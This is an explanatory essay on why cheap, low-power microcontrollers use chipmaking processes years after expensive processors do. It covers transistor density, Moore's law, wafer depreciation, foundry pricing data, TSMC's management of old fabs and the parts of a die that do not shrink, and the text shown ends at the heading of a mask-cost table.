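# How advances in transistor density reach cheap, low-power chips years later

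## What does it mean for cheap chips to lag behind the newest ones?

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, the electronic switches that store and process information. Every two or three years, chipmakers introduce a manufacturing process that fits more transistors into the same area. Expensive processors for phones and data centres use it first. The cheap chips in toys and electric toothbrushes start using it years or sometimes decades later, and some never do. The vast majority of chips cost less than a dollar, according to *Too cheap to matter* (Friday, Roussilhe and colleagues, 2026), which puts total sales at more than 400 billion chips a year.

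One of these chips sits inside a disposable vape that a hobbyist who goes by BogdanTheGeek used to host a website in 2025. Hackaday's *Hosting A Website On A Disposable Vape* (2025) identifies the chip as a PY32F002B from the Shanghai company Puya. It runs at 24 MHz, or 24 million clock cycles a second. It has 3 KB of RAM, the working memory that empties when the power goes off, and 24 KB of flash memory, which keeps its contents. A similar chip in a vape that Friday and colleagues examined controls the lights, the heating element, the battery and a small display. LCSC's *PUYA PY32F002BF15P6TU*, a distributor's product page, lists the chip at 18.5 cents each in a batch of five and 9.4 cents each in a batch of about 5,000.

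For comparison, the Commodore 64 home computer went on sale in August 1982 for $595, with a 1.023 MHz processor and 64 KB of RAM, according to the Trope Tank, which keeps several of the machines. The vape's clock is about 23 times faster, and its processor handles 32 bits at a time where the Commodore's handled eight. But it has only about a twentieth of the RAM. (The price gap flatters the chip a little, since $595 also bought a keyboard and a case.)

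The A20 Pro, the six-core processor in the iPhone 18 Pro that Apple (2026) announced in September, is at the other end of the market. 9to5Mac's *Apple announces A20 Pro chip with 2nm design and major performance gains* describes it as Apple's first chip on 2 nm technology, the newest process in volume production. The largest AI processors, from companies such as Nvidia, each hold more than 200 billion transistors.

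### Wafers, dies and fabs

Factories called fabs make chips many at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon that is usually 300 mm across at newer processes. A saw cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, each called a die until it is packaged. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. Apple and Puya both design chips and rely on foundries to make them.

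The vape's chip is a microcontroller, which combines a processor, memory and input-output circuits on one die, enough to run a simple device. Puya's includes timers, serial links and a converter that turns a voltage into a number. The engineer Jay Carlson reviewed the wider product family in *The cheapest flash microcontroller you can buy is actually an Arm Cortex-M0+* (2023) and found much the same circuits as in the parts he normally used, which cost about 20 times as much.

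Such a die is tiny. Zeptobars' *WCH CH32V003* (2024) measures the die of a rival microcontroller, which also sells for about ten cents, at 1.73 by 1.17 mm, or about 2 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so nearly 35,000 of these dies would fit on one, ignoring waste at the rim and in the gaps between dies. Each $1,000 of wafer cost therefore adds about three cents to the cost of a die.

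A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, such as 90 nm, 28 nm or 2 nm. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. When density rises, a designer can fit more transistors into the same area, or keep the same circuit and make the die smaller, which engineers call a die shrink. EmbeddedRelated gives the example of Intel's 8086 processor, which moved from a 3 micrometre process to one of about 2 micrometres. If the whole layout shrinks in proportion, the new die has four ninths of the old area, and more than twice as many fit on a wafer. Makers of expensive processors mostly use higher density to add transistors, but for a ten-cent chip with a fixed, simple function, the main benefit is the smaller die.

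### Why a 3 nm transistor is not 3 nm wide

Node names originally referred to the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, according to WikiChip's *Technology Node*. Intel's 500 nm process, for example, had gates 500 nm long. The names stopped matching around 1997, at first because gates shrank faster than the names did. The 250 nm process had 200 nm gates, and the 180 nm process had 130 nm gates. Later, the names shrank faster than the gates. Intel's gates stopped shrinking at 25 nm, at the 45 nm node, because shorter ones worked less well, and they got longer after the 32 nm node.

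Chipmakers kept making each new process name about 0.7 times the previous one, even after gate length stopped shrinking by that factor. They use 0.7 because shrinking a layout to 0.7 of its length and width roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), which doubles the density. Companies also apply the factor differently. WikiChip rates Intel's 10 nm process as comparable to other manufacturers' 7 nm.

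The transistors in the newest Nvidia processors are much larger than 3 nm, but it is easy to get this wrong, as Friday and colleagues do when they describe them as "around 3nm in size". If the 200 billion transistors in Nvidia's biggest product were each 3 nm square, they would cover 1.8 square millimetres, less than the area of a ten-cent microcontroller. They actually cover hundreds of square millimetres.

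Transistor density is a safer measure than the node name because it is a count of transistors divided by an area, and both mean the same thing at every company. However, memory packs more tightly than most other circuits, so two chips made with the same process can have quite different densities, and a manufacturer's headline figure usually describes a mix of circuits that gives a high density. The node name is still good enough for dating a process, as long as nobody treats it as a length or uses it for precise comparisons between companies.

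### What Moore observed

The steady rise in density is called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a research director at Fairchild Semiconductor who later co-founded Intel. Intel's *Press Kit* gives the popular version, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years with little rise in cost. Moore's original claim was narrower in a way that matters for cheap chips.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from the cost of each component on a chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a fatal defect, so the yield, the fraction of chips that work, falls. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components.

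A simple formula (not Moore's own) shows the shape. Let each chip have a fixed cost K and n components, and let the yield fall exponentially as n grows. Then

cost per working component = (K / n) × e^(n/N)

where N is the number of components at which only 37% of chips work. The cost is lowest when n equals N. With N at 50, a chip of 10 components costs 2.2 times as much per component as a chip of 50, and a chip of 200 costs five times as much. Better manufacturing raises N, and the cheapest size of chip grows with it.

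In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip, and observed that this number had been doubling about once a year. He expected it to reach roughly 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component down to a tenth, and 65,000 by 1975. The extrapolation was bold, since he had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

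Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth into its sources. He counted components on the most complex chips available rather than the number at minimum cost. Annual doubling since 1959 implied growth of about 65,000-fold. Larger dies accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called device and circuit cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less space between components. He thought this could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. That gives 32-fold growth over a decade, compared with about 1,000-fold from annual doubling.

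Neither statement implies that a given small chip gets cheaper on the newest process. The 1965 minimum is the number of transistors per chip at which a process has the lowest cost per transistor, and a vape needs far fewer than that number for a modern process. This hardly mattered in 1965 because the whole cost curve was falling, so simple circuits got cheaper along with complex ones. If the curve stops falling for simple chips, Moore's law can continue for large processors while the makers of small chips have no reason to move to a newer process.

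### Three different lags

People who say that cheap chips are "twenty years behind" may mean any of three things, and the numbers can be far apart.

Node lag is the number of years between a node's first volume production anywhere and its first use in a given class of chip. For phone processors it is very short. WikiChip dates the 2 nm node to 2025, and Apple announced a phone that uses it the following year. For ten-cent microcontrollers, even the node is hard to determine. Puya gives a process of 40 to 55 nm for its flash memory chips, but it may use a different one for the microcontroller in the vape. Zeptobars compared the die of the rival chip, the CH32V003, with that of an older, well-known microcontroller and guessed at a node of around 90 nm. The CH32V003 die was 4.39 times smaller in area, which is about what two full node steps would give. This method is rough because the two chips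 do not have identical circuits.

If the guess that the CH32V003 is made at 90 nm is right, the node lag for 90 nm in ten-cent chips is at most 20 years, because the node dates from 2003 and Carlson was already discussing the chip in February 2023. The lag would be shorter if another ten-cent chip reached 90 nm earlier.

Typical lag is the age of the process behind the average chip sold. It is generally longer, because old products stay on sale after new ones arrive. The PIC12C508 microcontroller was still on the market in 2013, and Zeptobars' *PIC12C508* (2013) gives its process as 1,200 nm. WikiChip's timeline begins with the later 1,000 nm node in 1984, so the process was at least 29 years old. One chip doesn't establish the average, but products like it raise the average age. A good figure for the whole market is hard to get because, as Friday and colleagues point out, the industry no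 longer publishes production by node.

The gap between first use and typical use shows up even at TSMC, which sells more advanced chips than anyone. Newtalk's *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the 2 nm node brought in 8% of wafer revenue, 3 nm 33%, 5 nm 28%, 7 nm 10%, and older nodes the other 21%. If we use WikiChip's dates and count everything older than 7 nm as only ten years old, the average dollar of wafer revenue came from a process about six years old. The average wafer probably came from an even older process, because customers pay more for wafers at new nodes. New nodes are expensive for TSMC too. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in the company's gross margin that quarter to larger shipments of 2 nm chips.

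Performance lag is the time it takes for a cheap chip to match an old expensive one, and it depends on which measure is used. Ten-cent chips had overtaken the 1982 Commodore 64 on clock speed by 2023 at the latest, so that lag was at most 41 years. But the microcontroller in the 2025 vape still had far less RAM than the Commodore 64, 43 years later. Performance depends on a chip's design as well as the process used to make it. For example, the design of a 32-bit processor lets it get more done per clock cycle than an 8-bit one on many tasks. A cheap chip can therefore catch up on one measure without a newer node, or move to a newer node and still have very little memory because its maker used the higher density to shrink the die.

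The delay lets forecasters predict future cheap chips from technology that already exists, which is much easier than guessing at technology nobody has built. If ten-cent microcontrollers adopt nodes about 20 years late, new ones in 2034 will use the 14 nm generation of 2014, whose density and power use engineers know well. This method depends on the delay staying roughly constant, and one rough estimate for one chip is weak evidence that it will. It also depends on using the right lag for the question. Node lag gives the earliest date at which a cheap chip with a certain density could appear. Predicting what most of the devices in people's homes will contain requires the typical lag, because node lag would give a date years too early. A forecast about a particular program, say one that needs 64 KB of RAM, has to track the RAM in cheap chips directly.

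## Why does a chipmaking process get cheaper as it ages?

Whether the delay stays constant depends on what causes it. One cause is that wafers from a given process tend to get cheaper over time. Several things lower the price at different times, though only some of them make much difference to the cost of a ten-cent chip. The new fab fills up, a larger share of its chips work, the foundry finishes writing off the equipment, and other foundries start to offer the same node.

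### A fab's first years

A chipmaker spends a lot on a new process before earning anything from it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, the successor to 2 nm, build the factories for it and bring them up to high volume. Factories are also getting more expensive. EmbeddedRelated cites a 2018 press report that put TSMC's 3 nm fab in Tainan at $19.45 billion, against roughly $1.5 billion for new fabs in 1998. Most of the money goes to equipment, which the consultancy Integrated Circuit Engineering estimated at 80% of the cost of a new fab in 1996.

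The equipment costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost of each wafer depends heavily on how full the fab is. A hypothetical fab has $6.6 billion of equipment and can process 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. If the foundry spreads the equipment cost over five years, it comes to $1.32 billion a year, or $2,200 a wafer when the fab is full. Everything else (silicon, chemicals, power, labour, maintenance, the building) adds $1,800, bringing the total to $4,000 a wafer. During ramp-up, the period between the first wafers and full production, the fab might run at a third of capacity. The equipment then costs $6,600 a wafer and the total is $8,400, even if the other costs per wafer stay the same.

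This effect helps explain why 2 nm chips lowered TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC had expected the ramp-up to lower it by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the 3 nm node's margin would not reach the company average until the second half of 2026, almost four years after production began in late 2022.

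Yield improves over the same period, as engineers track down the sources of defects. Some of this happens before customers buy anything: TSMC already had a yield close to 90% on an A14 memory test chip in July 2026, two years ahead of volume production. How much a better yield is worth depends on the size of the die. If fatal defects land at random,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose D falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The yield of a large 600 square millimetre processor rises from 5% to 55%, which cuts the cost of each working chip by a factor of 11. The yield of a 2 square millimetre microcontroller rises from 99.0% to 99.8%, which cuts its cost by less than 1%. Faults that ruin a whole wafer are a different matter, since they hit small chips as hard as large ones. But ordinary yield improvement is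 mostly a benefit to the makers of big processors, and it can't be the main thing that makers of ten-cent chips are waiting for.

### When the depreciation ends

The largest single drop in the recorded cost of a wafer comes about five years after the foundry installs the equipment. According to Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, TSMC uses straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal share of the purchase price each year, over five years for equipment and ten for facilities. A $100 million machine therefore adds $20 million a year in depreciation to TSMC's costs for five years and nothing after that. Jones states that the manufacturing cost of a wafer falls by more than half once a foundry has written off the equipment for a process.

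The invented fab follows the same pattern. Equipment depreciation makes up $2,200 of the $4,000 wafer cost, or 55%. This charge ends in year six, and the cost falls to $1,800. The building adds much less. If it accounts for the other 20% of the fab's cost, it costs $1.65 billion, or $275 a wafer when depreciated over ten years. When that charge also ends, the wafer costs $1,525.

Jones points out that foundries usually keep part of the saving, so their gross margins are lower on new processes and higher on old ones. Suppose our foundry sold its wafers for $6,000 at first and charges $4,500 after year five. The customer saves $1,500 per wafer, the foundry keeps the other $700 of the saving, and its gross margin rises from 33% to 60%.

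Jones had a financial interest in these figures because his company, IC Knowledge, sold the cost models behind them. Outsiders can't rerun the models, but he reports that their depreciation figures closely match the totals TSMC publishes. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, also confirmed the general pattern when an analyst asked what would happen to 3 nm after full depreciation. He said margins on earlier nodes were "generally very high" at that stage.

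Jonathan Goldberg of the consulting firm D2D Advisory estimated that 3 nm and 5 nm brought in 52% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 but only 27% of its operating profit, while 7 nm brought in 17% of revenue and 27% of profit. TSMC doesn't publish profit by node, so these figures depend on his assumptions. He charged all the depreciation to 3 nm and 5 nm because 7 nm launched in 2017, more than five years earlier. But any 7 nm machines that TSMC installed after 2019 would still have been depreciating in 2024. He also charged research spending to 3 nm and 5 nm, even though he thinks most of it goes to nodes that are not yet in production. Both choices make the old nodes look more profitable, so I would trust his finding that 7 nm had a higher margin more than his estimate of the gap.

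Foundries depreciate each machine over five years from when it starts work, so machines added later are paid off later. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm because of demand for AI chips. It plans to start volume production at new 3 nm fabs in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Machines that start work in 2028 will carry depreciation until 2033, eleven years after the node's first volume production. A forecaster who only adds five years to a node's launch date will therefore expect cheap wafers too early.

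### Accounting cost and cash

A foundry pays for a machine when it buys it, and depreciation spreads that expense over several years' accounts. The end of depreciation doesn't by itself give the foundry more cash, so it isn't obvious why prices should fall then.

Suppose a maker of chips for toys offers our foundry $2,500 a wafer in year three. In the accounts, each wafer costs $4,000, so the order loses $1,500 a wafer. But running the machines costs at most $1,800 a wafer in cash, so if they would otherwise sit idle, the foundry gains at least $700 a wafer by taking the order. It turns the order down because a phone-chip designer will pay $6,000 for the same wafer. By year eight the phone-chip designer has moved to a newer node, $2,500 may be the best offer left, and the foundry accepts it.

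On this account, the price falls because the customers who pay most have left, rather than because the depreciation schedule ends at about the same time. The two are connected, since a foundry has to earn back its investment before those customers go, and managers who answer to shareholders may refuse work that shows a loss on paper. But if those customers stay longer than usual, wafers can remain expensive long after the machines are paid for. TSMC wrote much the same in its 2006 annual report, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, where it said that wafer prices for a given technology typically decline over its life and that supply and demand mainly set them.

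The same arithmetic explains why old fabs run for so long. Once the machines are in place, a fab is worth running as long as a wafer sells for more than the cash cost of making it, unless there is a better use for the machines or floor space.

### What customers paid for wafers

Foundries keep their prices secret, so large sets of real transactions are valuable. *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement* (Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, 2017) uses 6,253 wafer purchases from 2004 to 2010. The Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body, collected them in a survey covering about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made worldwide. Each record includes the price, the country of the foundry, the size of the wafer, the number of layers and the line width (the smallest feature the process can reliably print, which corresponds to the node name). The average wafer cost $1,204.

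A regression estimated how much each feature added to a wafer's price, holding the other features and the purchase date constant. It uses the logarithm of price, so a coefficient of c means that the feature multiplies the price by e^c. Relative to a 180 nm baseline, the coefficient for 65 nm is 0.676, so a 65 nm wafer of the same size cost about twice as much (e^0.676 ≈ 1.97). If every dimension shrank in proportion, the 65 nm wafer would hold (180/65)², or about 7.7, times as many transistors.

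The table applies the same calculation to the other line widths. The first column of results uses Byrne and colleagues' coefficients, the second assumes ideal shrinking, and the third is the first divided by the second. All three are relative to 180 nm.

| Line width | Wafer price | Transistors per wafer, ideal | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 0.85 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| 250 nm | 0.94 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
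| 180 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 130 nm | 1.43 | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| 90 nm | 1.61 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 65 nm | 1.97 | 7.7 | 0.26 |
| 45 nm | 2.62 | 16 | 0.16 |

The real gains were smaller than this. Newer designs tend to use more layers of metal wiring, and each extra layer added about 8% to the price, so a 65 nm wafer with three more metal layers than a 180 nm one cost about 2.5 times as much. Real circuits also don't shrink perfectly. But even if density was only four or five times as high at 65 nm as at 180 nm, transistors were clearly cheaper on the newer wafer.

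Most customers stayed on older nodes anyway. In 2010, 65 nm made up 8% of wafers in the sample, 180 nm made up 26%, and line widths of 250 nm and above made up 41%. Part of the reason is the cost of a new design and mask set, which a small, cheap chip takes a long time to earn back. On wafer price alone, a company whose chip shrank well should have moved as soon as it could.

The same data show prices falling as processes aged. An index of what customers paid for wafers of unchanging specification fell by 11.4% a year, from 100 at the start of 2004 to 45 at the end of 2010. The average price of a wafer fell much less, from $1,321 to $1,126, because customers kept moving to more advanced ones. At 11.4% a year a price halves in a little under six years. It would therefore take about that long for a 65 nm wafer to fall to what a 180 nm wafer had cost at the start. (This treats an average over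 all nodes as if it held for 65 nm in particular, so it is only a rough guide.)

Depreciation probably doesn't explain all of the fall. More than two thirds of the wafers in the sample were made with 180 nm or older processes, and some of the equipment that made them was probably already more than five years old when the period began. Competition is the other obvious cause, and it is the paper's main subject.

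Taiwan, where TSMC dominated, was generally the first to offer each node, and Chinese foundries followed at least two years later. On average, a wafer from China cost 25.7% less than one from Taiwan. This was partly because China made more wafers with older technology, but the gap was still 17% for wafers with the same line width, size and number of layers. The discount was largest soon after the Chinese foundries entered, and it narrowed to about 8.5% five years after the last major supplier had entered.

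Byrne and colleagues think newcomers had to offer discounts because switching foundries is hard. A customer who moves an existing design has to pay for new masks, which cost more than $1 million a set in those years, and engineers have to retune the production line. But most designs last five years or less. As old designs retire, more customers are choosing a foundry for a new design, so the newcomer no longer needs such a large discount. From detailed yield data for 65 nm, industry publications and interviews, the researchers found it very unlikely that the discount shrank because the Chinese fabs started with poor yields and caught up. They treat the remaining 8.5% gap as a real difference in quality, such as weaker engineering support.

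For cheap chips, therefore, when the first foundry launches a process matters less than when the second and third do. A company designing a new ten-cent chip has no old masks to abandon, so it can buy from a newcomer while the discount is largest. However, the data end in 2010 and cover foundries that were at least a generation behind the leading edge, so the 17% figure can't be assumed to hold for Chinese 28 nm wafers today.

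### Estimates for newer nodes

For more recent processes, people often quote estimates from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET put the 2020 price of a 300 mm TSMC wafer at $3,984 for the 16/12 nm node, $5,992 for 10 nm, $9,346 for 7 nm and $16,988 for 5 nm. The 5 nm node was brand new then and 16/12 nm was about five years old, so the figures suggest that a wafer loses more than three quarters of its price in five years.

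Jones wrote his article to criticise these numbers. In TSMC's accounts from 2004 to 2018, depreciation came to 24.93% of revenue. CSET estimated how much capital each wafer used up and divided it by that percentage, so every price is almost exactly four times the capital figure. This method treats running costs and profit as a fixed multiple of depreciation at every node, but a new node has heavy depreciation and a thin margin, and an old one has the reverse.

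Jones also objects to CSET's depreciation rate of 25.29% a year. Under TSMC's actual schedule, even brand-new 5 nm capacity loses slightly less than 20% a year, with equipment and buildings combined, and the equipment for an old node such as 90 nm loses nothing. He concludes that CSET's prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, although not by a factor of ten.

For 5 nm, CSET started from $16,746 of investment per wafer of yearly capacity and counted 25.29% of it, or $4,235, as depreciation. If four fifths of the investment is equipment and one fifth is buildings, TSMC's depreciation schedule gives 18%, or $3,014. With the same factor of four, this change in the rate alone lowers the price from about $17,000 to about $12,100. This isn't Jones's own estimate, and it keeps CSET's other assumptions.

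EmbeddedRelated later calculated an even lower price, about $8,300 a wafer, by dividing TSMC's 5 nm revenue in early 2022 by a trade-press figure of 120,000 wafers a month. The trade-press figure could easily be wrong. Two years had also passed, but TSMC was raising its prices at the time, which makes ageing a less likely explanation for the gap. CSET's table exaggerates how much cheaper old wafers are, because its prices are too high for new wafers and too low for old ones.

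### Why old nodes stay in production

If a process is worth running whenever its wafers sell for more than their cash cost, old nodes should stay in production as new ones are added, and for a long time at TSMC they did. EmbeddedRelated calculated the company's revenue from each node over the twenty years to 2022. Revenue from 150 and 180 nm was roughly level throughout, and revenue from 65 nm and 40 nm also held up well after their early years. Revenue from 90 nm and 110/130 nm declined but did not disappear.

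An old node's share of revenue can shrink even when its revenue doesn't. The share of TSMC's revenue from 65 nm and 40/45 nm fell from about 40% in 2013 to barely 10% in 2022, mostly because revenue from newer nodes grew. When a node's revenue stays level, its output may even be growing. If the price of a 180 nm wafer fell by 5% a year for twenty years, TSMC would have to sell 2.8 times as many wafers to earn the same amount. Without production figures by node, outsiders can't tell whether output has grown.

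TSMC deliberately keeps its old fabs in use. At a company event in 2019, TSMC's Cheng-Ming Lin said, "We have never closed a fab or shut down a process technology." A year earlier, Lin had mentioned one exception, a rented fab that the company gave back to the government. When customers for ordinary digital chips move to a newer fab, TSMC looks for other work to fill the old one, such as image sensors, pressure sensors and chips that need special kinds of memory. But the claim about process technologies is slightly overstated. TSMC stopped reporting revenue from 10 nm within a few years of launching it, and Goldberg puts 20 nm at 0% of revenue in 2024. If the leading customers leave a node quickly, it may never become cheap.

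For most of its history, Intel did the opposite and sold old equipment to make room for new. Its own processors became obsolete within about a decade, and it had few outside customers to fill an old fab. In 2013 it closed its last fab for 200 mm wafers, in Hudson, Massachusetts. By 2022 it was telling investors that it wanted to keep old equipment in use for longer, as TSMC did. Old nodes therefore stay in use for so long partly because foundries can keep a fab busy with thousands of other companies' designs.

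Friday and colleagues argue that chipmaking processes keep accumulating because of the industry's finances. Developing a node costs several billion dollars, so manufacturers run it at low cost and large scale for as long as they can, in old fabs that need little or no new investment. A 350 nm chip uses a process from 1995, and most of the dozen or so generations since then are still in production. Because the price of each chip falls, manufacturers have to sell more of them to keep their revenue up, which Friday and colleagues blame for chips turning up in products that hardly need them.

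A company keeps a fab open because each wafer still sells for more than it costs to process. Money already spent on development is no reason to keep the fab open, because closing it would not recover that money. The expected decades of sales matter earlier, when the company decides whether to develop the node.

The cost of making a wafer also depends on the age of the fab, not only the age of the process. Companies are still building new fabs for mature nodes, and a new fab starts its depreciation from zero however old the process is. TSMC is adding mature capacity in Japan for image sensors and in Germany for cars and industrial equipment. A 28 nm wafer from one of these fabs may cost more to make than one from a fifteen-year-old line in Taiwan.

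### TSMC starts closing old fabs

TSMC can no longer say that it has never closed a fab. In August 2025 it announced that it would stop making chips on 6-inch (150 mm) wafers within two years and consolidate its 8-inch (200 mm) production (Lee, 2025, *TSMC to phase out 6-inch wafer production over two years*, Reuters). It then had one 6-inch fab and four 8-inch fabs in Taiwan. In April 2026 it said it would wind down Fab 2, its 6-inch fab, and Fab 5, an 8-inch fab that mainly makes chips from gallium nitride, a material for power electronics. TSMC wants to use the space to support leading-edge production.

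Neither closure removes much capacity for ordinary microcontrollers, but the reason for them matters to the cheap-chip lag because it is the exception to the cash argument. The old fabs could presumably still cover their running costs, but their floor space had become more valuable for something else.

Other mature work is moving to Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry in which TSMC owns a large stake. TrendForce's *TSMC Offloads Gear to Vanguard JV in Singapore* (2025) reports that TSMC's board approved selling $71 million to $73 million of equipment to a joint venture between Vanguard and the Dutch chipmaker NXP. *TSMC offloads older tools to VIS* (Chen and Hsiao, 2025) reports a sale to Vanguard itself that November.

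A much bigger transfer may be on the way. *TSMC Reportedly Set to Shift 80% of 8-Inch Output to Affiliate VIS* (TrendForce, 2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC will gradually move about 80% of its 8-inch output to Vanguard. That would be about 4 million of TSMC's roughly 5 million 8-inch wafers a year, more than the 3.4 million or so that Vanguard could make in 2025. The newspaper cited unnamed chip design companies, and TSMC has not confirmed the figure. In May 2026, TSMC (2026) announced that it would sell up to 8.1% of Vanguard's shares, out of its 27.1% holding, but would continue to outsource some production and license technology to Vanguard.

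If the transfer goes ahead, the old processes will continue under another owner. This matters more for cheap chips than the two closures, because much of the older production uses 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. The combination of 200 mm wafers and 180 nm was the best seller in Byrne and colleagues' data. Customers may have to requalify their chips on Vanguard's lines, and they may not pay less, because Vanguard was reportedly at full capacity in early 2026 and raising prices by 10 to 15%.

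The trend at 28 nm, the newest of the mature nodes, is less clear. TechNews' *傳縮減 28 奈米產能，台積電：成熟製程策略不變* (2026) reported a market rumour that TSMC had cut its 28 nm production from about 200,000 wafers a month at the start of the year to 150,000 in June. TSMC replied that its strategy for mature nodes had not changed. According to TSMC, Wei said a month later that the company was adding mature capacity in "the higher value-added segment" and that demand for more ordinary mature chips was weak. His statement is compatible with the rumour, since TSMC could add specialised lines in Japan and Germany while cutting commodity production in Taiwan.

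TSMC is also converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, though it has not said how many. Normally, the 5 nm tools from 2020 would now be nearly fully depreciated and starting to become available to customers with smaller budgets. Each converted tool instead goes back to making chips for the customers who pay most, which leaves less 5 nm capacity for cheaper chips in the 2030s.

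## When is a newer process worth its cost for a small, cheap chip?

Falling wafer prices bring a node within reach of small chips, but a designer has to compare the cost of finished chips. For one chip, that is

cost per chip = (W × A) / (S × Y) + P + F / N

where W is the price of a wafer, A the area of the die, S the area of the wafer, Y the yield, P the cost of packaging and testing one chip, F the one-off cost of the design and mask set, and N the number of chips sold. A newer node raises W and F. In return it reduces A, but only for the parts of the chip that shrink. If a fraction f of the old die can't shrink and the new node is k times as dense, then

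new area = old area × (f + (1 − f) / k)

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on f. A 4 mm² chip is made on a 300 mm wafer that costs $2,000 on the old node and $4,000 on a new node with four times the density. The example assumes that every die works and that no silicon is wasted at the wafer's edge.

| | Old node | New node, 60% can't shrink | New node, 10% can't shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
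| Die area | 4 mm² | 2.8 mm² | 1.3 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 17,700 | 25,200 | 54,400 |
| Silicon cost per chip | 11 cents | 16 cents | 7 cents |

When 60% of the die can't shrink, the die loses 30% of its area, but each square millimetre costs twice as much, so the silicon cost rises by 40%. When only 10% can't shrink, the silicon cost falls by about 4 cents a chip. If the design and masks cost $10 million more than on the old node, the company has to sell about 250 million chips at that saving to recover the difference, or 25 million a year for ten years.

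With these wafer prices, the break-even value of f is one third. Above that, the move raises the cost of the silicon however many chips the company sells. Higher density alone can't make the 60% chip break even, because the 2.4 mm² that doesn't shrink would cost almost 14 cents even if the rest of the die shrank to nothing. The chip would break even if the new wafer's price fell to $2,860, or 1.43 times the price of the old one. Because the gap between wafer prices narrows over time, different chips can reach the same node many years apart.

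Packaging and testing costs dilute any saving on silicon. If they are 5 cents per chip on either node, a 35% cut in the cost of the silicon lowers the total cost of the chip by only 24%.

### What does not shrink

Digital logic and memory shrink well because their transistors mostly have to switch on and off. Analogue circuits handle continuously varying voltages, such as the signal from a temperature sensor, and often rely on pairs of closely matched transistors. Random differences between the two transistors fall roughly with the square root of their area, so halving the differences takes about four times the area. An accurate circuit therefore needs big transistors even on a process that can make much smaller ones. Radio circuits also contain coils, whose size depends on the radio frequency.

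Newer transistors also tolerate less voltage. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists a normal supply of 2.5 volts at 250 nm and 0.9 volts at 28 nm. At the lower voltage, an analogue signal must fit into a smaller range, where the same amount of noise does more harm. The chip may also need extra circuits to convert signals from outside it.

Texas Instruments' *Why 45- to 130-nanometer process nodes matter* puts analogue and radio transistors at over 60% of the die on the company's typical microcontroller, wireless or radar chip. That share would rule out the new node in the example above. Texas Instruments has an interest in the argument, since it makes chips at 45 to 130 nm and is spending heavily on new fabs, and it gives no measurements to support the figure.

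EmbeddedRelated independently measured one chip, Raspberry Pi's 40 nm RP2040 microcontroller, from a photograph. Memory and digital logic fill about 47% of the die. The voltage regulator, USB transceiver, clock generator and analogue-to-digital converter take up about 12%, and a ring of connection pads and the circuits that drive them takes up the remaining 40% or so. The analogue area is much smaller than the Texas Instruments figure, but around half of the die is still hard to shrink. The RP2040 also has an unusually large amount of RAM, which raises the digital share.

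Circuits described as hard to shrink can still get smaller. The RP2040's USB transceiver takes 0.09 mm², while a 2006 article that EmbeddedRelated cites gave 1.0 to 1.2 mm² for common designs at 130 to 180 nm. The older designs may have supported faster USB speeds, so the comparison may overstate the reduction. Large digital chips often shrink less than advertised. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that most designs would gain about 30% in density at 3 nm, compared with a headline figure of 56%.

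The pads set a more rigid limit on die size. They are metal rectangles where the packaging factory attaches wires. On the RP2040 they measure about 66 by 54 micrometres, and a wire needs about the same room at any process node. If n pads sit around the four sides of a square die and each takes up a length p of the edge, the die's area must be at least (n × p / 4)². With p at 70 micrometres, 64 pads need at least 1.25 mm² and 128 pads need 5 mm².

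Engineers call a chip pad-limited when its pads, rather than its circuits, set its size. The W65C02S, a modern relative of the Commodore 64's processor, is an example. Its core fills only about 35% of the die at 600 nm, so a newer node would leave more empty silicon in the middle without making the die smaller. The designer could fill the gap with memory, but that is only worthwhile if customers want it.

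Pads probably don't keep the cheapest microcontrollers from shrinking. The ten-cent CH32V003 has at most 20 pins, and 20 pads would fit around a die far smaller than its current 2 mm².

### What masks cost

A fab builds up a chip in layers and prints each layer's pattern through a mask. The newest chips need more than 60 printed layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. Baas, in lecture slides from the University of California, Davis, attributes the rising cost of mask sets to the finer features on each mask and to the larger number of masks, because the fab has to split the finest layers over two or more of them.

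The table gives estimates for a full mask set. The 2016 figures come from Khazraee and colleagues, the 2018 figures from Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs*, and the 2020 figures from another article by Jones, SemiWiki's *Economics in the 3D Era*.

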